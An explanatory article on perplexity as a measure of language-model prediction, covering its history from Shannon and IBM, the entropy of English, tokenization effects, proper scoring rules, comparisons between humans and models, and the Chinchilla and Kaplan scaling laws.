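# Perplexity: How Language Models Are Scored on Predicting Text

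## What perplexity measures and where it came from

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is usually a word or a piece of one. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which a good model would give "blue" and "clear" fairly high probabilities and "refrigerator" a very low one. Perplexity is based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options at every token. Lower is better, and the lowest possible value is 1, which a model would get if it gave every token in the text a probability of one.

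Speech researchers at IBM coined the term "perplexity" in the 1970s for a measure of how hard a speech recognition task was. Perplexity has since become the usual score for language models of every size, and large language models are trained to lower its logarithm on their training text.

### From one prediction to a score

The log loss of a single prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so 1/2 gives 1 bit and 1/4 gives 2. If the model gave the token a probability of zero, the loss is infinite, and so is the perplexity of the whole text. To avoid this, builders of early models based on word counts had to move a little probability onto sequences the models had never seen, a technique called smoothing.

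The average log loss over the N tokens of a text is the model's cross-entropy on that text, and perplexity is 2 raised to that average:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity = 2^H

Many papers use natural logarithms. The unit is then the nat (about 1.44 bits), and powers of e replace powers of 2, but the perplexity is the same.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 in turn, the losses are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. They total 8 bits, an average of 2 per token, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. The perplexity can also be computed from the product of the probabilities, 1/256, which is the probability the model gives the whole text. The fourth root of that product is the geometric mean of the probabilities, 1/4, and the perplexity is one over that mean.

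That 1/4 does not measure the share of tokens the model would have guessed right. The model's top choice could have been right all four times, since a token with a probability of 1/8 is the top choice if every other token has a lower probability. It could also have been right only on the first token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the difference with a toy language of three color words. Their model gives red a probability of 0.8 and green and blue 0.1 each, and the test text is four reds and a blue. Guessing red every time would be right 80 percent of the time, but the perplexity is 1.89, and one over that is 0.53. A model that gave the three colors equal probabilities would have a perplexity of exactly 3.

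Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only how common each word is had a perplexity of 962. Perplexity fell to 170 for the model that also used the previous word, and to 109 for the one that used the previous two.

Entropy belongs to the source of the text and not to any model. It is the average log loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, and no predictor can do better on average:

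H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If eight horses race with winning chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four, the entropy is 2 bits. The perplexity is 2², or 4, so the outcome is as uncertain as a race among four evenly matched horses. In a language, each token depends on the ones before it, so the entropy is defined as the limit that the average entropy per token approaches as the text grows.

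### Shannon's guessing game

Nobody has a table of the true probabilities of English, so Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, relied on people, who know a lot about the statistics of their own language even though they can't write them down. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), a subject read a passage up to some point and guessed the next symbol, which was one of 26 letters or a space. The subject kept guessing until they got it right. In one run of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess, 8 on the second and 3 on the third, and only 8 took more than five guesses.

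A passage written out as guess numbers (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 2 and so on) holds the same information as the original text. To show why, Shannon asked the reader to imagine the subject's twin, identical "mathematically, not just biologically", who would make the same guesses in the same order and so could rebuild the passage from the numbers alone. The text and the number sequence therefore have the same entropy, but the numbers are far easier to study because most of them are 1s. If q₁ is the share of symbols the subject guesses on the first try, q₂ the share on the second, and so on, the entropy per symbol is at most −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ and, for an ideal guesser, at least Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i.

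With 100 preceding letters known, these bounds came to 1.3 and 0.6 bits. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter, compared with nearly 4.8 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. The figure is rough because it rests on about a hundred symbols, and because he relied on rough calculations to argue that the lower bound still holds for a human guesser.

Shannon's estimate has held up surprisingly well. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated his game with four language models on web text, and with 100 characters of context the loss fell within his bounds. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Llama-3.3-70B over 925 Reddit stories and got 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13. At three to four characters per token, that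 is also close to one bit per character. But Scheibner and colleagues also found that the loss on web text keeps falling slowly as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off, so one bit per letter is better read as the value for a page or less of context than as a constant of English.

### A measure of difficulty for speech recognition

Shannon wanted to know something about English. The engineers at IBM who took up his mathematics wanted to know how hard a job they had set their machine. Speech recognizers of the 1970s worked on sentences from small artificial grammars, and researchers described the difficulty of a task by the size of its vocabulary or by its branching factor, the number of words that could come next. Jelinek, Mercer and colleagues (1977), in *Perplexity*, used counterexamples to argue that neither will do. Their figures for three well-known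 tasks make the case:

| Task | Vocabulary size | Dynamic branching factor | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |

The first two tasks have practically the same vocabulary, but one has more than three times the perplexity of the other. Branching factor is also misleading, because it makes the Carnegie Mellon task (CMU-AIX05) look almost five times as hard as the Raleigh task, even though the Carnegie Mellon task has a slightly lower perplexity. Both older measures count options without accounting for how likely each one is.

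In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that IBM introduced perplexity because participants in a competing project, funded by the US defense research agency ARPA, had introduced branching factor, which he called a "false measure". He estimated that IBM's Raleigh grammar, which produced sentences like "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", had a perplexity of about 7, while the ARPA project's grammar had a perplexity of only 2. He was not a neutral witness, but the argument against counting options does not depend on his account. He also granted that perplexity measures difficulty only approximately, because it ignores which words sound alike, and the abstract of the 1977 paper includes an acknowledgment of "certain weaknesses".

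When the engineers used an artificial grammar, they knew the true probabilities because they had written them. Around 1978, the group moved on to sentences from IBM's office correspondence and had to estimate the probability of each word. They used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, based on counts of three-word sequences. By then, perplexity had become a score for a model as much as for a task.

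### An upper bound on the entropy of English

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) applied the same approach to Shannon's question at a much larger scale. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, they built a trigram model from 583 million words of newswire, encyclopedias, Canadian parliamentary debates, office mail and depositions from a court case involving IBM. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, 500 samples of American prose printed in 1961, and obtained a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character.

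This paper does not report a perplexity of 247 per word, although secondary accounts often credit it with that figure. The figure is also inconsistent with the paper's own counts. The corpus has 5.96 million characters and 1,014,312 tokens, so 1.75 bits per character is about 10.3 bits per token, or a perplexity of more than 1,200.

The title speaks of an upper bound because a model's cross-entropy can never fall below the entropy of the source on average. Write p for the true probabilities and m for the model's. The difference between the two averages is

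H(p, m) − H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / m(x)]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or the model's excess loss. It cannot be negative, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the average of m(x)/p(x) under the true probabilities is at most 1, whose logarithm is 0. Excess loss is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, which is also why log loss is a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score to honest probabilities. The average loss of any model, however crude, is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of English, and a better model gives a tighter bound. Brown and colleagues got a valid bound from a trigram model, though they thought the idea "almost moronic" as linguistics. Their figure is higher than Shannon's, partly because their model had to predict 95 printable characters, including capitals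 and punctuation, and probably also because people predict English better than trigrams do.

The bound holds on average, so a model can score below the entropy on one short passage by chance. A single long sample is enough to estimate the average if the source is statistically regular, with probabilities that do not drift over time. Jurafsky and Martin point out that natural language does not quite meet that condition.

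The guarantee also fails if the model was built using any information from the test text. Brown and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model assigns a probability of one to the test sample and zero to everything else. Its cross-entropy is zero, but it has learned nothing about English. Even if they had only restricted their own model to characters that occur in the Brown Corpus, its cross-entropy would have dropped and would no longer have been a valid bound. Jurafsky and Martin add that repeated testing on the same text also leaks information, since the builder keeps changes that happen to work well on that text. It is hard to be sure that a model trained on much of the web has not seen a given text, so Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC news articles in their tests.

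### Log loss as compressed length

Shannon's example of the twin describes a compression scheme, and a language model can take the twin's place through arithmetic coding. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the actual token. The sender then divides that part in the same way for the second token, and so on through the text. The width of the final interval, P, is the probability the model gave to the whole text. Identifying that interval takes about −log₂ P bits, which is the total log loss. The receiver runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the tokens. In the four-token example, the interval shrinks to 1/2, 1/8, 1/64 and finally 1/256, for a loss of 8 bits. The formula in Brown and colleagues allows 9 bits for the code, but the extra bit is negligible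 in a long text.

So at 1.75 bits per character, the trigram model could compress the Brown Corpus from 5.96 million bytes to about 1.3 million. Brown and colleagues report 4.46 bits per character for a simple Huffman code, which gives common characters short codes, and 4.43 for the standard Unix program *compress*. The comparison somewhat favors the trigram model, because *compress* starts with no statistics about the text. With the trigram model, both the sender and the receiver need statistics from 583 million words, which the 1.75 bits do not include.

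### When a low perplexity is no compliment

The perplexity of the horse race or the Raleigh grammar describes a known distribution, without a model, but the perplexity of a trigram model on the *Wall Street Journal* depends on both the model and the text. A high value can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the text is difficult. Comparing models on the same text shows which is the cause.

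Researchers also use perplexity to judge text that a model has written. They compute the text's perplexity under a separate model and take a low value as a sign of fluency. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested this practice on models that they had pushed toward a given topic, such as carrots. Across their experiments, the rank correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was 0. Some outputs had low perplexity because they were fluent, and others because they repeated one sentence about being a carrot, which made them easy to predict. Fluent, original sentences could have high perplexity. The correlation might be different for a set of outputs without the repetition, but perplexity does not measure quality if repetitive text can score well.

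### Tokens, characters and bytes

Two models' perplexities may not be comparable even when measured on the same text. Perplexity is an average per token, and models split text into tokens differently. A model whose tokenizer makes smaller pieces spreads the same total loss over more tokens, so its perplexity is lower even though it doesn't predict the text any better.

Suppose a text of 400 bytes. Model A cuts it into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 10, and model B cuts it into 80 tokens and has a perplexity of 15. A looks well ahead. But A's total loss is 100 × ln 10, or 230 nats, and B's is 80 × ln 15, or 217. B gave the text the higher probability and would compress it into the smaller file. Dividing the total by something that no tokenizer can change puts this right:

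bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A gets 0.83 bits per byte and B gets 0.78. Dividing by characters instead of bytes works the same way, and *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (Bauwens, 2024) gives the conversion from token-level perplexity.

The effect is large enough to change rankings. For their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, Taylor and McCoy ran models from five families on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and recomputed each perplexity as if every model had used Llama 3's tokenizer. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8 percent more tokens than Llama's. The correction raised the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99 and that of Gemma 3 27B only from 4.74 to 4.90, which moved Mixtral from clearly ahead of Gemma to slightly behind it.

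A string can often be split into tokens in more than one way ("bedrock" may be one token or two), and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the splits. Evaluators normally count only one split, which makes the loss a little too high. Brown and colleagues did this too, and noted that their upper bound still holds because the error only makes it looser.

Bytes and characters are not neutral units for comparing models across languages. For example, an English letter takes one byte, while a letter in another script may take two or three. Researchers usually address this by comparing models on translations of the same sentences, assuming that the same meaning carries the same information. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) object that log loss measures Shannon information, which depends on the wording, so two paraphrases in the same language can differ in how predictable they are.

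## Perplexity as a forecaster's log score

Dividing a model's loss by the number of tokens, characters or bytes changes only the unit. The loss itself is a sum of forecast scores. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2. Its score is the log loss on the token that comes next. The statistician I. J. Good proposed rewarding forecasters this way in 1952.

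### Why the log score rewards honesty

A simpler scheme would score forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, but it would reward them for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of a website where people forecast world events, gives the example of a fair die. A forecaster who believes the die has a one in six chance of landing on six scores 0.72 on average by reporting that probability, 0.80 by reporting 5 percent, and even more by reporting zero.

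The log score gives a forecaster no reason to misreport. A forecaster who reports q when the true probabilities are p loses, on average, the entropy of p plus an excess, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The excess is zero only when q equals p. This is because the average of a logarithm equals the logarithm of the average only if the quantity inside, here q(x)/p(x), is the same for every outcome, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that ratio must be 1. The log score is therefore strictly proper. This also holds for a whole text, because the model's forecasts don't affect which token comes next, so it can't improve its expected score by distorting one forecast to help another.

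The table compares the log score with the Brier score for a day with a true 80 percent chance of rain. The Brier score, another strictly proper rule, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none).

| Reported chance of rain | Average log loss (bits) | Perplexity | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 0.160 |
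| 0.9 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 0.170 |
| 0.99 | 1.34 | 2.53 | 0.196 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.200 |

The honest forecast of 0.8 scores best under both rules, but they rank the other two forecasts differently. The overconfident forecast of 0.99 beats 0.5 under the Brier score but does clearly worse under the log score, which penalizes it 6.6 bits for each dry day.

### Why text prediction uses the logarithm

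The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the log loss on a text is the same whether a forecaster predicts it all at once, word by word or letter by letter, as long as the underlying probabilities are the same.

Unlike the log score, the Brier score can rank two forecasters differently depending on how their predictions are grouped. The mathematician Randall McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives an example with two independent events, rain in New York and rain in Tokyo. One forecaster gives each city a 1/2 chance of rain, and the other gives New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5. It rains in both. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster wins, 0.484 to 0.5, if each city is scored separately and the scores are added. If the weather in the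 two cities is scored as one question with four possible answers, the first wins, 0.75 to 0.844. The log losses are 2 bits for the first forecaster and 1.91 bits for the second either way. With a Brier-type rule, a change of tokenizer could reverse the ranking of two language models even if neither changed the probability it gave to any text.

Scoring whole texts with the Brier score is also impossible in practice, because the calculation requires the probability of every text that could have occurred. McCutcheon gives the parallel example of a knockout tournament with 64 players, which can unfold in 2⁶³ ways. The log score can be calculated from only the forecasts for the 63 matches that took place.

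Statisticians call a rule local if it looks only at the probability of what happened. With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper rule that is local, apart from trivial changes such as a different unit. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966, and the core of the argument is short. Let f(q) be the loss for giving probability q to the outcome that happened. With three outcomes, the expected loss is

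p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(1 − q₁ − q₂)

If the rule is proper, the expected score is lowest when the report matches the truth, so its slopes with respect to q₁ and q₂ must be zero there. That requires p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂) = p₃f′(p₃). Since the true probabilities could be anything, p × f′(p) must be a constant, and only logarithms have that property.

The proof assumes that f has a slope. McCutcheon dropped this assumption and required only that the loss fall steadily as the probability rises, reaching zero at certainty. A version by José Bernardo (1979) also allows the rule to add a fixed amount for each outcome, which leaves the forecaster's incentives unchanged. The result requires at least three outcomes. With two, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so even the Brier score is local, and the rain example could not have singled out the logarithm. A vocabulary of 50,000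 tokens meets this condition.

Whether locality is a virtue is debatable. McCutcheon thinks it is, and gives the example of a coin toss followed by a die roll only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7 but disagree about the die. If the coin lands heads, the die is never rolled, yet the Brier score still penalizes Amy for her die forecast. On the other side, *Scoring Rules* describes two forecasters who give the same probability to the number of goals actually scored in a soccer match, though one also gives substantial probability to very different numbers. The log score gives them the same score. Perplexity likewise gives no credit for near misses. If two models give the right word the same probability, one that spreads the rest over synonyms scores no better than one that spreads it over nonsense.

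### The unbounded penalty

Shuford and his coauthors had doubts about their own result. They were thinking of exams, and asked how a teacher could give a student a score of minus infinity. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the rule treats assigning zero probability to a very unlikely event as an "unforgivable sin". He also objected that it gives too much weight to differences between tiny probabilities, such as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, when forecasters often have no good grounds for choosing one over the other.

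McCutcheon replies that the penalty is mild for anyone who avoids exactly zero, since even giving an event a one-in-a-trillion chance brings a penalty of only about 40 bits if it happens. Someone who believed the event had zero probability would accept any bet against it, and would lose every bet if it happened. For language models, the infinite penalty is mostly theoretical, because the function that turns their outputs into probabilities (the softmax) gives every token a probability above zero. Metaculus avoids the problem by limiting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent.

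Selten also wanted a rule to treat errors symmetrically, so that reporting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.8 raises the expected penalty as much as reporting 0.8 when the true probability is 0.99. The Brier score does this, adding 0.036 in both cases. The log score adds 0.62 bits for the first error and 0.26 for the second. Which rule is fairer depends on how one views overconfidence, but McCutcheon shows that the symmetry has a drawback. Two errors with the same Brier penalty can receive different penalties once each forecaster adds a correct forecast of an independent event and the scorer grades the pair as one question.

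A language model could train on any strictly proper scoring rule, at least token by token. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) tried the Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability of the right token by the length of the whole probability vector. Translation and summarization models trained from scratch did best with the log score and worst with the Brier score. The settings came from earlier work with the log score, which may have favored that score.

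Shao and colleagues got different results when they switched rules partway through training. They took an English–German translation model trained on the log score and continued its training with one of the other two rules. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.6 to about 28, while its log score fell markedly. For Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, using the Brier score in instruction training raised BLEU by more than 3 points on average across four translation tasks. On a set of smaller translation tasks, however, a model already trained to avoid overconfident predictions got slightly worse after the switch, until the researchers adapted the new rules to discourage overconfidence too.

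Strict propriety determines which forecast earns the best possible score, and that forecast is the same under all three rules. Real models never match it, and the rules rank imperfect models differently. Strict propriety therefore doesn't guarantee that, of two flawed models, the one with the lower perplexity will write the better translation.

### Betting on the next letter

Thomas Cover and Roger King turned the log score into money, or at least into play money, in 1978. Shannon's subjects had only ranked their guesses, which left a wide gap between his upper and lower bounds. Cover and King's subjects divided their capital among the 27 possible symbols, at odds of 27 for 1. A subject who stakes a share b on the symbol that comes next ends the round with 27b times the capital. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives the capital after n symbols, starting from 1, as Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b(x₁, …,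 xₙ), where the last factor is the product of the winning shares. Taking logarithms gives

(1/n) log₂ Sₙ = log₂ 27 − average log loss

A bettor's capital grows fastest when the stake on each symbol is proportional to its probability, so betting rewards true probabilities, as any strictly proper score does. Even a perfect bettor's average growth rate, in bits per character, cannot exceed log₂ 27 (about 4.75) minus the entropy. Subtracting a bettor's actual growth rate from log₂ 27 therefore gives an upper estimate of the entropy. A subject with a loss of 1.3 bits per character would multiply their capital about elevenfold with each character, on average.

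Kontoyiannis (1997), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, reports that individual subjects' bets gave estimates between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, and that Cover and King got 1.25 to 1.35 by combining the bets. He considered these the most reliable estimates of the time, but they rest on 75 characters from a single sentence. His string-matching estimator gave results from 1.25 to 1.84 on five passages of the same length from Jane Austen, so the choice of sentence matters a good deal. Mahoney says that people also tend to bet too much on unlikely symbols, which would push the estimate above the true entropy.

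Kontoyiannis wanted to know why people did so much better than computers, whose best result then was about 1.46 bits. He suggested it was because people follow a text over long distances and understand what it says.

### People against language models

By 2022, language models had overtaken people at predicting the next token. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) began with a widely repeated claim that people have a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human some sentences sounded, without predicting any text, and the researchers extended a curve far beyond their data.

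Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments on web text. In one, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token, seeing the answer after each guess. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters, over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice helped little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses were right between 26 and 32 percent of the time. Unfamiliar tokens probably lowered people's scores, because the gap between people and models narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words.

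Shannon's subject did far better at guessing letters, but letters are easier to guess than tokens. Most letters fall in the middle of a word the reader has already recognized, while a token is often a whole word.

A top guess says nothing about the rest of the forecast, so the other experiment estimated human perplexity. No one can write down 50,000 probabilities, but people can compare two. Each of 54 participants saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one sampled from the smallest GPT-2 model, and stated how likely it was that a given candidate was the real one. Write h(x) for the probability a person gives to token x, and y for the real token. Because all the probabilities add up to 1,

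h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)]

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The researchers estimated the sum from about ten sampled tokens per passage, giving more weight to tokens that GPT-2 rarely produces.

Shlegeris and colleagues scored the answers with a log rule, multiplying each score by the probability GPT-2 gave the real token. Without this weighting, a participant who thought GPT-2 wrote exactly like a person would have answered 50 percent every time, whatever they believed about the passage. Let h be the participant's probabilities for the next token and g be GPT-2's. Candidates x and y appear with x as the real token in proportion to h(x)g(y), and with y as the real token in proportion to h(y)g(x). The weighting gives both cases the same factor, g(x)g(y), which cancels. The best answer for the probability that x is real is then h(x) / (h(x) + h(y)), regardless of what the participant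 thinks of GPT-2.

People's estimated perplexity was higher than that of the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This ranking is more reliable than any particular figure for human perplexity. The experiment covered only 120 passages and assumed that everyone shares the same probabilities. Participants could choose from only 11 values between 1 and 99 percent, and some found the scoring hard to follow. Their scores also didn't affect their pay, which was a flat $15. Shlegeris and colleagues think the result partly reflects how bad people are at stating calibrated probabilities, rather than how bad they are at anticipating text. One known error makes people's perplexity look lower than it is, because a sum estimated from so few samples tends to understate the loss.

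A model that writes much worse than people can still predict text better than they do. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a forecaster has to put the right probability on every possible one, including the names and numbers that a stranger happened to use.

### Forecasting the world instead of a text

Metaculus applies the log score to forecasts of elections, prices and wars, and since 2024 it has run tournaments that compare AI systems with professional forecasters. The series, now called *FutureEval*, uses a head-to-head score, which *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* defines as 100 × ln(bot prediction / pro prediction). This is the difference between two log scores, multiplied by 100, so it also gives the ratio of two perplexities. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that the ten best bots, as a team, scored 20.03 points below ten professionals, so the professionals typically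 gave about 1.22 times as much probability to what happened.

The gap has since almost closed. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the professionals had the better forecast on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the log scores were nearly tied, with a gap of 1.25 points.

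A forecaster's log score uses the same arithmetic as perplexity, but the questions are chosen and weighted differently. Metaculus chooses questions because someone cares about the answers, and it can give related questions less weight so that they don't count as separate evidence. A language model is scored on predicting whatever text happens to be in the corpus. In a medical note, the "of" in "a dose of 50 mg" counts as much as the "50", and a model can lower its perplexity by predicting either one better.

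Neither kind of forecaster knows the entropy, so a score on its own doesn't show how much of the loss better forecasting could have avoided. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes the problem, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels in the difference. Text provides far more questions for such a comparison. A single long novel provides more than 100,000, while the spring tournament had 99 shared questions and a margin of error of 3.6 points either way.

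Those 100,000 questions already have answers, though, and the model may have read them in training. If so, a low loss reflects memory rather than prediction. The bots on Metaculus can search the web for news, but they can't look up the result of next month's election.

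## Scaling laws: from computing power to loss to task scores

A large language model costs so much to train that developers want to know how good it will be before they start. They first use the amount of computing power planned for training to predict the model's loss on text it has not seen. They then use that loss to predict its scores on downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. For each step, researchers fit a formula called a scaling law to small models and extrapolate it to large ones. Forecasts of loss are much more reliable than forecasts of task scores.

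### From computing power to loss

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the average log loss in nats per token is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to its limited training. Both shrink toward zero as N and D grow, leaving only E. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of the text, which is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve. Under that interpretation, the other two terms add up to the excess loss.

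Their fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats

That is a perplexity of about 6.9.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit. They recovered 240 data points from the colors in one of the original charts and found that the published formula did not match them well. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the fit worse. The revised constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion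 training tokens.

| Model and constants | E | Loss from size | Loss from data | Total (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| Chinchilla, revised | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| Gopher, original | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| Gopher, revised | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 | 7.4 |

Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same computing power to train. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03 nats, but its extra data lowers it by 0.06 to 0.09. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of downstream tasks.

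The revision changes Chinchilla's predicted loss by only 0.04 nats, but it cuts the estimated excess loss from 0.25 to 0.16. The predicted total is close to measured losses, while E lies far outside the data. E estimates the entropy only if both penalties keep shrinking along the same curves indefinitely. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had used a formula with no constant term. For models limited only by their size, it was L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076, which fit the paper's results over six orders of magnitude. Taken literally, this formula implies that loss would approach zero as models grow, and so that text has no entropy. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually, but their data did not show where.

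E also depends on the text and the tokenizer. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results on C4, a collection of web pages, and found E to be about 1.87, assuming that α and β are equal. A fitted floor can also reflect the limits of the models rather than the entropy of the text. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) trained models of one size, with about 1.3 billion parameters in their layers, on increasing amounts of data. The loss leveled off toward 0.957 bits per byte for models that read tokens and 0.897 for models that read single bytes. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.855 on the same text, below both floors, so neither floor was the text's entropy.

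### Dividing computing power between size and data

Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. At the best split, shifting a little computing power from size to data no longer changes the loss, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives a best N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best D that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of C, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale.

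With the revised constants, both sides of the equation are about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so its 20 tokens per parameter were close to ideal. With the original constants, the sides are 0.028 and 0.046, which means that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best ratio under those constants is about 70 tokens per parameter. That contradicted the other two methods in the 2022 paper, which both supported a ratio near 20. The new fit agrees with those two methods.

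Kaplan and colleagues had given very different advice in 2020. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. Under their advice, a developer with ten times the computing power would make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. The earlier advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, many of which trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

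Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and the 2020 study had lowered it on the same schedule for short and long runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They recreated the 2020 setup and corrected one thing at a time, measuring how fast the best model size grew with computing power.

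| Setup | Exponent of C for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Recreation of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the computing power used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning other training settings for each size, with no lowering | 0.50 |

The 2020 study's own figure was 0.88, which a correction for batch size (the amount of text per training step) lowered to 0.73. The last layer accounts for much of a small model's computation, so leaving it out distorts the comparison with larger models. The warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted so long that small models needed extra data to get past it. Fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run made little difference, and the final setup matched the 2022 result without this adjustment.

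Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. The 2020 study had excluded embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. Excluding them from the 2022 formula, at the model sizes used in 2020, gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.74 without embeddings and 0.49 with them. The two explanations overlap, but in the experiments of Porian and colleagues, correcting the count closed less than half the gap.

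### Scaling laws in very small models

Small models caused most of this confusion, and many researchers concluded that scaling laws fitted to them are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that the laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters if researchers tune the training settings, or hyperparameters, thoroughly enough. They fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 16, the fitted law was still unusable, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

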